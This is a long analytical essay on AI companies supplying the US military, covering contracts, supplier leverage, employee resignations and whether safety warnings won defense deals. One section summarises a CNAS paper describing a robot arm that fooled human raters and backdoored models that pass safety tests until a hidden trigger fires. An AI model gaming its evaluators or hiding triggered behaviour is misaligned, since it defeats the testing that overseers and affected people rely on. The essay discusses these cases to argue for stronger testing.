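1. Armed forces will use AI whether or not a particular company supplies it.
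2. A supplier can influence how they use it.
3. A company that cares about safety will use that influence well.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm the company's product does and the respectability the company lends to military AI.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that joining GenAI.mil would let it help shape technical norms. In its July principles for national-security partnerships, it added that working with agencies should help identify uses for which AI is "not yet ready".

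Anthropic puts more weight on who ends up with the technology. In a January essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He kept to this position after the Pentagon labeled his company a supply-chain risk, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences. Anthropic therefore sees a stronger American military as one of the benefits of taking part. Someone who doesn't want a stronger American military will need more evidence of restraint before agreeing that taking part helps.

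### The national-security case

Some people think developers should supply the military even if they get no say in how it uses their models. OpenAI wrote in February that AI could help "deter adversaries, and prevent future conflict". CNAS reports that the Chinese military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, so a refusal by American developers would not keep such models out of war. Another argument is that developers have a duty to the people who fight. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman, said in 2025 that troops facing modern threats must have modern technology, according to The Intercept. President Trump later accused Anthropic of endangering troops, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amodei replied that his company was patriotic.

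These are good reasons to give soldiers AI that works, but they don't justify skipping the tests that would show whether it does, because a unit that relies on bad translations is not well equipped.

The national-security case also includes an argument about democracy. OpenAI states in its principles that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to the public. Amodei agrees that private companies should not take part in operational decisions. A vendor that could veto a lawful operation would have a power that nobody elected it to use.

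That argument is convincing for individual operations but less so for what a company agrees to sell, because the government can buy from someone else. Elected lawmakers had also left much of the question, including the rules for autonomous weapons, to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon also accepts vendors' judgment in some settings. In June, Emil Michael said that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He wants vendors to restrict what they release to the world but not what they sell to the military. This is consistent if the military, unlike hackers, answers to Congress. But Congress can hold the military to account only if it knows how the models are used, and Senator Warren complained in July that Congress had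 learned almost nothing.

### Alignment as a defense problem

Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue for bringing alignment research into defense in *Off Target*, a CNAS paper from March 2026. They say the military's main problem with AI has been its limited capability, but will soon be whether anyone can trust it.

They distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making a targeting system more capable should reduce its random mistakes, but if the system has learned to look for the wrong targets, it will find more of them. As an example of how a system learns the wrong goal, they cite a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A model that writes intelligence reports could similarly learn to make them look rigorous without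 being rigorous.

Withers and his colleagues think military work may make the problem worse. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an army needs a model that keeps secrets, helps deceive the enemy and supports the use of force. The model must do these things only when someone has authorized them.

Part of the CNAS paper supports working closely with developers. Researchers at Anthropic built models that passed standard safety tests and behaved normally until a hidden trigger set off harmful behavior. An army that tests only the finished model could miss such a flaw, so it needs to know how the developer trained the model. But CNAS also recommends that the government stop relying on developers' claims, support independent evaluators, and run exercises that assume the model is working against its users. Khlaaf, who also wants independent assessment, could accept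 much of this.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also supports a lot of AI safety research, funded *Off Target*. The paper is therefore an example of ideas from the catastrophic-risk field entering defense policy, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe, but Withers and his colleagues use those ideas to ask for more testing. They do call the urgency of Hegseth's January strategy "appropriate". They also treat alignment as separate from general reliability, so if the Pentagon followed only their advice on alignment, it could end up with a summarizer that pursues its assigned goal but misunderstands the dialect.

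### Would the military use AI anyway?

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known test of whether one company's refusal matters. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against the contract to analyze drone footage, and that several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the episode made the company wary of defense projects in general.

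Google's withdrawal from Maven may have delayed the program but did not stop it. By 2026 the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets in Iran. The protest did lead Google to pledge publicly not to build weapons, and the pledge stayed in its principles for nearly seven years. If Google had stayed, it might have had some say in how Maven developed, but there is no way to know whether it would have used that influence.

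The premise that armed forces will use AI anyway also becomes truer as companies act on it. When Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, it could point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the next company can point to Google. The premise is realistic for a single developer deciding alone, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if all the leading developers had refused. The military could still have used a downloadable model such as Llama, but it might have had to accept a weaker model or wait longer.

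### What influence have suppliers had?

Suppliers have had some influence. The military used Claude for about a year under Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI runs its own filters on classified networks, and its security-cleared engineers work with the military. All four developers with 2025 contracts agreed to joint exercises. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy.

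OpenAI's best-documented success is the ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans that it added to its agreement on March 2. Its employees and customers deserve some of the credit. According to Nolan, the original deal set off staff protests and a customer boycott, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

Google got much less. Under its contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, considers that wording legally empty because the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. The contract also gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's agreement seemed to contain a real guarantee about some surveillance, but that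 unpublished parts of the agreement might undermine that guarantee.

Secrecy limits any supplier's influence. More than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai in April that the company could rule out harmful uses only by refusing classified work. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It also writes that powerful AI should be deployed only where an appropriate person can oversee it, but this person may be a government official rather than anyone at OpenAI. If a company can't see how analysts use its model, it is unlikely to notice when they stop checking the model's summaries.

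Suppliers may also come to depend on the customer they hope to influence. A contract worth up to $200 million is minor for Google, which belongs to a group of technology companies that is on track to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The government's power over a company's other business matters more. Federal agencies and private customers reconsidered their ties to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and Nolan notes that Google could cite legal and business risks as reasons to sign.

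Staff also move between AI developers and the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national-security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Her experience could help OpenAI write limits that work in practice, or it could make the company more sympathetic to what the Pentagon wants.

### If a rival would supply the same model

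If a rival would immediately supply an equivalent model, a company does little extra harm by joining a military program, but it also has little leverage when it threatens to leave. The invented numbers below illustrate this tradeoff.

Suppose an army wants to use the message summarizer for 24 months. Without precautions, it puts ten wrong men on target lists each month. A careful company offers to supply the model if linguists check the original message before anyone acts on a name. This check would halve the errors. If the company refuses to sell, a rival will supply an equally good model without the check, either at once or after a delay. The table shows the number of wrong men listed over the 24 months.

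| Wait for a rival's model | Careful company refuses | It joins without the precaution | It joins and gets the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 | 120 |
| 6 months | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| 12 months | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| No rival appears | 0 | 240 | 120 |

If the army can get a rival's model immediately, the company adds no errors by joining and could prevent 120. But the army then has little reason to accept a burdensome precaution, since the rival's model comes without one. If no rival appears, the army may accept almost any condition, but the company is responsible for 120 errors that would not otherwise have happened.

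Joining looks best when replacing the company would take a moderate amount of time. With a six-month wait, the army would lose something by rejecting the precaution, and joining with the precaution leads to 60 fewer errors than refusing to join. In general, joining reduces errors if the company prevents a larger share of them than the share of the period the army would otherwise spend without a model. For a six-month wait in a 24-month period, the company would have to prevent more than a quarter of the errors.

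The example leaves out the mistakes human interpreters would make during the wait and the attacks a good summary might prevent. Counting those would make joining look better. It also leaves out how joining affects what other companies feel free to do, which could make joining look worse.

Anthropic was hard to replace when it became the first frontier developer on classified networks. That gave it some bargaining power, but its model also gave the military something it could not easily get elsewhere. By February 2026, rivals were ready to sign. Hegseth chose to switch even though the Pentagon still needed about seven months to move most of its classified work to other models.

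Anthropic also declined to use its remaining leverage, the threat of cutting off the military. Amodei offered Claude at nominal cost, with engineers' support, for as long as the changeover took, because he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat. A company that cares about safety may be less able than others to make such a threat credible.

In *Off Target*, CNAS advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check the other's. This is sensible engineering, but it makes each supplier easier to drop. Pentagon staff can already choose between Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, although the two are not perfect substitutes. An official quoted by Military Times recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text.

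### When a replaceable supplier can still help

A supplier can sometimes influence how an army uses its model without making threats, because armies also want to avoid bombing the wrong people. If an engineer shows a commander that the model often drops the word "not" when translating one dialect, the commander may add a check because it improves the operation. The supplier can make a difference this way even if a rival could replace it, provided that the rival's engineers would have missed the problem or not mentioned it. The customer also has to be willing to listen, and according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's help with making autonomous weapons more reliable.

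Limits shared by all developers would solve more of the problem. If every developer required linguists to check the originals, the army in the example could not avoid the check by switching developers. It would make 120 errors whichever developer it chose, so no developer would add to the total by taking part.

Early in 2026, nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed an open letter called "We will not be divided", which asked their leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was seeking a contract with the same safety guidelines as Anthropic's, and hoped for a solution that would work for other companies. OpenAI then signed a contract with a weaker clause on autonomous weapons within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.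 A joint refusal is fragile because each company can gain business by breaking it. Competitors that agree not to sell could also face antitrust challenges.

Limits set by law are stronger because they bind the customer as well as every vendor. Elected representatives would also set them, which answers the Pentagon's objection to vendors setting policy. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it supports legislation on subjects including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei's January essay calls for new legislation to protect civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

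Congress has begun to address testing. According to CNAS, the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards that apply before they buy a model, including a commercial model for classified use. Strict standards could do more to reduce the risks of the message summarizer than either company's red lines.

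### Do careful companies use their influence well?

OpenAI's July principles include some good provisions on system safety. AI must be "reliable enough for the purpose". OpenAI also recognizes that a human reviewer may defer to the system or have no time to check it, and says it will consider whether people can exercise real judgment, not just whether a human is "nominally in the loop".

The principles also permit more than a reader of OpenAI's red lines would expect. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about such things as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to approve each action by a weapon. In the earlier example of drones hunting rocket launchers in a desert, an officer makes roughly these decisions before launch, so the principles might allow the drones. OpenAI nevertheless calls the principles consistent with its contractual ban on directing autonomous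 weapons. The principles also allow targeting work, subject to "heightened scrutiny".

OpenAI compares its future decisions to common law, in which past rulings guide later ones. Courts generally publish their rulings, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company", so outsiders won't be able to tell from this process how often it turns the military down. OpenAI also hasn't published what failure rate would count as reliable enough.

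### Employees who objected

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tried to win limits from inside the company. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen to ten people it could hardly replace, or perhaps to one. The Pentagon could reason about its vendors in much the same way. Turner chose to appeal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition to him.

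Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed it to policy staff, but Turner says it led to nothing before Google signed the Pentagon deal. Turner resigned in June. Dean left later in the summer, though Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the deal. This is the account of one participant, who could not see everything senior managers did in private.

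In a version he posted on Substack as turntrout, he points out that Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also quotes Hassabis saying "nothing's changed about our principles", although Hassabis co-wrote the post that accompanied the end of Google's ban on weapons.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's defense agreement (Oreskovic, 2026). She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security", so she was not rejecting defense work. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she objected to OpenAI announcing the deal before it had defined the guardrails well enough.

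Google's staff had less power in 2026 than during the Maven protest. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its workforce, asked the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. The April 2026 letter drew around 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and Google's closure of internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal. In May 2026, DeepMind's British workers voted to unionize over military contracts, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* page.

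More resignations followed in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google seemed to have little ability to monitor them after delivery (Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation for speaking out, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, and prohibits retaliation (Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*).

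These departures weaken the claim that a careful company will use its influence well (premise 3). The company's caution depends partly on employees who argue for it, and a controversial contract can drive out the ones who care most. Resigning may still help by informing the public, but it leaves fewer people at the company to object to the next deal.

### The respectability a company lends

The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried more about precedent than about current uses. He said models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but that developers who accept "all lawful purposes" now will find it hard to tighten the terms when more capable models arrive. On this view, a respected company can do harm by signing a permissive contract, even if a rival would have supplied the same model, because signing makes the terms look normal.

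A company can also set a stricter precedent. Anthropic's two limits became the standard by which employees and journalists judged the later deals, and OpenAI felt the need to explain how its agreement protected the same limits. Anthropic could refuse so visibly because the military was already using its model. This somewhat supports taking part, at least for a company that states its limits publicly and will accept being replaced.

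Google's agreement is much harder to defend on these grounds. Google gave up any veto and agreed to adjust its filters on request, so it lent its name to classified military AI and got very little influence in return.

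## Would developers have turned to defense work anyway?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have sold AI to the Pentagon even if they had never warned about catastrophe. If so, their warnings did not cause the turn to defense work (part of claim 5). At least five other causes could have led them there: revenue, competition with China, the change of US administration in January 2025, the war in Ukraine, and the military's demand for any model good enough to be useful.

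Revenue explains why a company would want defense work, while co-option explains how the company got it. Both can be true, since a developer could have used its reputation for safety to win contracts it wanted for the money. Revenue weakens claim 5 only if the developer could have won the contracts just as easily without that reputation.

### Timing

For each explanation, the table shows when developers would have turned to defense, and which of them would have won work, if that explanation were the main one.

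| Explanation | When | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Co-option | After prominent warnings of catastrophe | Those that warned most |
| Revenue | Once models could do paid work | Those keenest to sell, especially if they had little other income |
| Competition with China | As Chinese models caught up | American companies, including makers of open models |
| New administration | After January 2025 | Companies on good terms with it |
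| Ukraine | After February 2022 | Makers of drones, anti-drone systems and targeting software |
| Military demand | Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | Any company with a good enough model |

The Pentagon wanted AI well before anyone was warning it about frontier models. Toh and Ayoub report in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that Pentagon contracts with companies specializing in AI have grown exponentially since Project Maven began in 2017. Technology companies also won large defense contracts for products they could sell without warning of catastrophe. Before ChatGPT existed, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but the contract never led to an effective prototype. In 2022 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle won a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Google's pledge not to build weapons was still in force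 at the time.

ChatGPT then got the military interested in generative AI. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts with nearly 323 companies over two years, 20% more than in 2021 and 2022 but an average of only about $2 million per company. A month later, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but said the relationship with Silicon Valley "could be huge".

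The developers' best-known warnings also came after ChatGPT. Their leaders signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use eight months later. Co-option would explain that sequence, but so would ordinary demand, since models capable enough to worry their developers would also interest militaries.

The Trump administration did not start the developers' turn to defense work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all relaxed their rules before Trump took office, and NBC News reported that the July 2025 awards were already being planned under President Biden. The administration had more effect on the terms and pace of the work. It demanded "any lawful use", and *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes its January 2026 AI memos as a sign of opportunities for technology companies new to defense.

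The war in Ukraine explains a narrower set of deals. Toh and Ayoub say it partly inspired the Pentagon's spending on autonomous drones, which fits OpenAI's work with Anduril and the drone-swarm contest. The war has little to do with a chatbot that drafts compliance checklists. It also showed the value of testing, since autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam.

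### Comparing the companies

In July 2025, four companies that had warned about AI to very different degrees received defense awards with the same $200 million ceiling. If warnings won contracts, the companies that warned most should have done better than the others.

| Company | Record on catastrophic risk | July 2025 award | May 2026 classified agreement | Other reasons to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
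| Anthropic | Central to its identity | Yes | No | Claude already ran on classified networks |
| OpenAI | Chief executive signed the 2023 statement | Yes | Yes | Maker of ChatGPT |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed it | Yes | Yes | Leading models and an existing cloud contract |
| xAI | Little as a company, though Elon Musk had warned for years | Yes | Yes, as part of SpaceX | A capable model; possibly Musk's political ties |
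| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Not a main theme | No | Yes | Existing cloud contracts |
| Nvidia | Not a main theme | No | Yes | Chips and open models |
| Reflection | None known | No | Yes | Planned open models; possibly its investors |

The equal ceilings are weaker evidence against co-option than they look, because xAI joined late. Glenn Parham, who helped negotiate deals for the Pentagon's AI office, told NBC News that nobody had held discussions with xAI by the time he left in March 2025. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said. If Musk's ties to the administration got xAI onto the list, its award is little evidence of how officials had judged the other three companies, whose leaders had all signed the extinction statement. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in September 2025 that the circumstances raised questions about whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration"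 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), which is a reasonable concern but not evidence that he did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made some of the most capable models, so officials who cared only about capability would have picked them too. A company with excellent models and no interest in catastrophic risk would be a better test, and Meta comes closest. It got no award in July 2025, which fits the co-option argument, but it was already giving Llama to defense agencies for free, so the Pentagon had less need for a contract.

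The best direct evidence for co-option is the Pentagon's announcement, in which CDAO praised frontier companies because they "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the technology. The contracts that The Intercept obtained also required all four companies to help forecast risks. But the announcement's praise for addressing benefits and risks comes last in a sentence that first credits the companies with the most advanced models and with research on their use, and it extends to xAI, which had done little to earn it.

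By May 2026, a company plainly didn't need a record of warning about AI catastrophe to get defense work. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could supply the computing. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes the choice of Nvidia and Reflection as a push toward open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that openness improves safety and security, so he too used safety as a selling point, though in a sense unrelated to catastrophe.

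Reflection had not released a model. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner in one of its investors, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carried a Reuters report. Warren asked Hegseth whether any official had discussed the award with Trump Jr. or his representatives. This family connection does not show that anyone acted on it.

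The idea that the military wanted "any capable model" doesn't fit all the evidence either. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. An intelligence unit choosing a model to summarize messages would presumably feel the same way about one that read Arabic unusually well. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that the White House reopened talks with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted, after the company unveiled Mythos. Officials seem to have wanted the best models they could get on their own terms.

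A defender of claim 5 could answer that warnings raised the standing of the whole industry. On this view, once Anthropic and OpenAI had persuaded officials that frontier AI was a matter of national security, xAI and Nvidia could benefit without issuing warnings of their own. Comparing AI companies with one another cannot detect an effect they all shared. Palantir and Anduril are a better comparison because they sell military technology and have not relied on warnings that their own products might destroy humanity. According to Toh and Ayoub, both have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Technology companies could evidently win a lot of military business in these years without warning of extinction.

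### How much was the money worth?

The Intercept reported that OpenAI's 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), put the company's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. NBC News reported that each of the four awards had a minimum of $2 million, or $1 million a year if all of them ran for two years.

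| Company and date | Annualized revenue | Share at the ceiling | Share at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Under 0.5% | Under 0.005% |
| Anthropic, start of 2025 | About $1 billion | 10% | 0.1% |

Relative to revenue at roughly the same date, the award was about six times as important to Anthropic as to OpenAI. Comparing Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2025 with OpenAI's at the end inflates that figure to 20. Anthropic's revenue grew several times over during 2025, so the award soon mattered much less to it.

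Actual payments may be far below the $200 million ceiling in the headlines. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, identifies a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, which is less than 2% of that ceiling. Secret contracts could be worth more. The command's former head, Paul Nakasone, sits on OpenAI's board, and a well-connected director is another way to gain standing with the Pentagon without warning it about AI's dangers.

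These sums are too small to explain OpenAI's turn to defense by themselves, but money could still have been a motive, because companies make decisions based on what they expect to earn later. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget was $1 trillion, and Toh and Ayoub estimate from several years of spending forecasts that AI-related programs for autonomous systems and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Congress added what Valinsky calls "a large sum" for AI and offensive cyber operations in 2025, and technology companies have been "jostling for that money". Anthropic told a court that it expected government sales to reach billions of dollars within five years.

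A small contract can also bring benefits beyond its revenue. Approval for classified networks makes the next sale easier. A company that officials regard as a partner may find it easier to influence regulation, and that influence could be worth far more to OpenAI than $100 million a year.

Revenue alone also can't easily explain why Anthropic was the company that refused the Pentagon's terms, since the award was a larger share of its income.

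### The race with China

Competition with China is a separate cause, because someone can worry about it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Hegseth cited it when he told the Pentagon to accept more risk. Doug Matty, the AI office's chief, said in the 2025 announcement that AI was transforming the department's ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". The competition also helps explain Nvidia's and Reflection's involvement, since, according to TechSpot, officials increasingly see American open models as a strategic answer to Chinese ones.

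Developers encouraged this worry. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government on national security in exchange for relief from 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. So a developer did openly seek lighter regulation in return for help with security, but the threat it cited was China.

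In 2023, six months before OpenAI dropped its ban, Amodei combined the two threats. He told a Senate subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, and that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. His testimony is a fairly good example of what Khlaaf and Myers West describe, since a developer warned of disaster while arguing against stopping.

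Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes both companies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the trade of safeguards for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

1. A country that moves faster will keep its lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He thinks it makes no sense to give up safeguards for an advantage that disappears so quickly.
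2. Safeguards slow innovation substantially. He cites a US government pilot in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work.
3. Getting there first makes a country safer. He expects deregulation to help adversaries spread disinformation, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to leave everyone with AI that nobody can control.

Each country's fear also increases the other's. In 2023, China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri thinks the race leads both governments to avoid binding international limits, because each fears they would hold it back more than its rival.

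Abiri's evidence on innovation is rather thin. The people who joined the pilot may already have liked the framework, and a voluntary framework differs from a binding rule. He also writes mostly about regulating developers rather than about how an army tests what it buys. His third argument complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's case, because he uses warnings about biological weapons and uncontrollable AI to argue for more oversight, not less.

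A defender of speed could reply that if China is only months behind, a delay of a few months is enough to lose the lead. Toh and Ayoub report that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims the West has already lost its ability to deter China because of regulation and bureaucracy. Sankar has a commercial interest, since Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, but the delays were real. New suppliers told Reuters that getting onto secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer and now takes less than three months. With an 18-month wait, American analysts could be using an older model than their Chinese counterparts even if every American laboratory were a year ahead.

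Whether that answer succeeds depends on how the Pentagon saved those 15 months, which the public accounts don't break down. If officials cut duplicate paperwork, they sped up the process without making it less safe, and Abiri would have little to object to. If they cut the time spent testing whether a model drops the word "not", the troops got a newer model that they had less reason to trust.

### Effect, intent and the missing files

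Developers would probably have turned to defense work anyway. Military demand and the prospect of revenue were enough to attract companies that never warned of catastrophe, and the race with China gave both the companies and the military a reason to hurry. The warnings may have made some deals happen sooner or made them easier for staff to accept, but nobody has shown that they were necessary.

The fall in proof may also have causes other than developers' safety talk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) credits Silicon Valley companies with remaking defense contracting. Toh and Ayoub report that industry leaders have gained more say over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about the industry's lobbying power. But lobbyists can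 argue for faster buying by citing China and bureaucracy, without redefining "safety".

An effect and an intention would leave different traces. If warnings influenced officials, the evidence should be in the government's files, even if no developer planned it. If developers used the warnings as a sales method, the evidence should be in their own. Four kinds of document would help most:

- Source-selection files record why officials chose a supplier. Those from early 2025 would be the most direct test of claim 2, though they may be thinner than usual because the awards were prototype agreements.
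- Emails and meeting notes could show whether officials repeated a developer's warning when they argued for a contract or for less testing. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that she had asked for all the Pentagon's communications with xAI about its classified agreement.
- Lobbying records are partly public, but the standard disclosures list subjects and spending, not what the lobbyist said. Briefing papers and drafts would be more useful.
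- Internal memos from the months before OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google changed their rules could reveal motive. An executive who wrote that talk of catastrophe opened doors at the Pentagon would come close to proving the strong version of the argument. Memos about customers, China or staff morale would point elsewhere.

Records of companies the Pentagon turned down would be just as useful, because the comparison so far includes only companies it chose. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether negotiations with any other AI companies had failed, and why. If officials rejected a company with excellent models because it had no record on safety, claim 2 would look much stronger.
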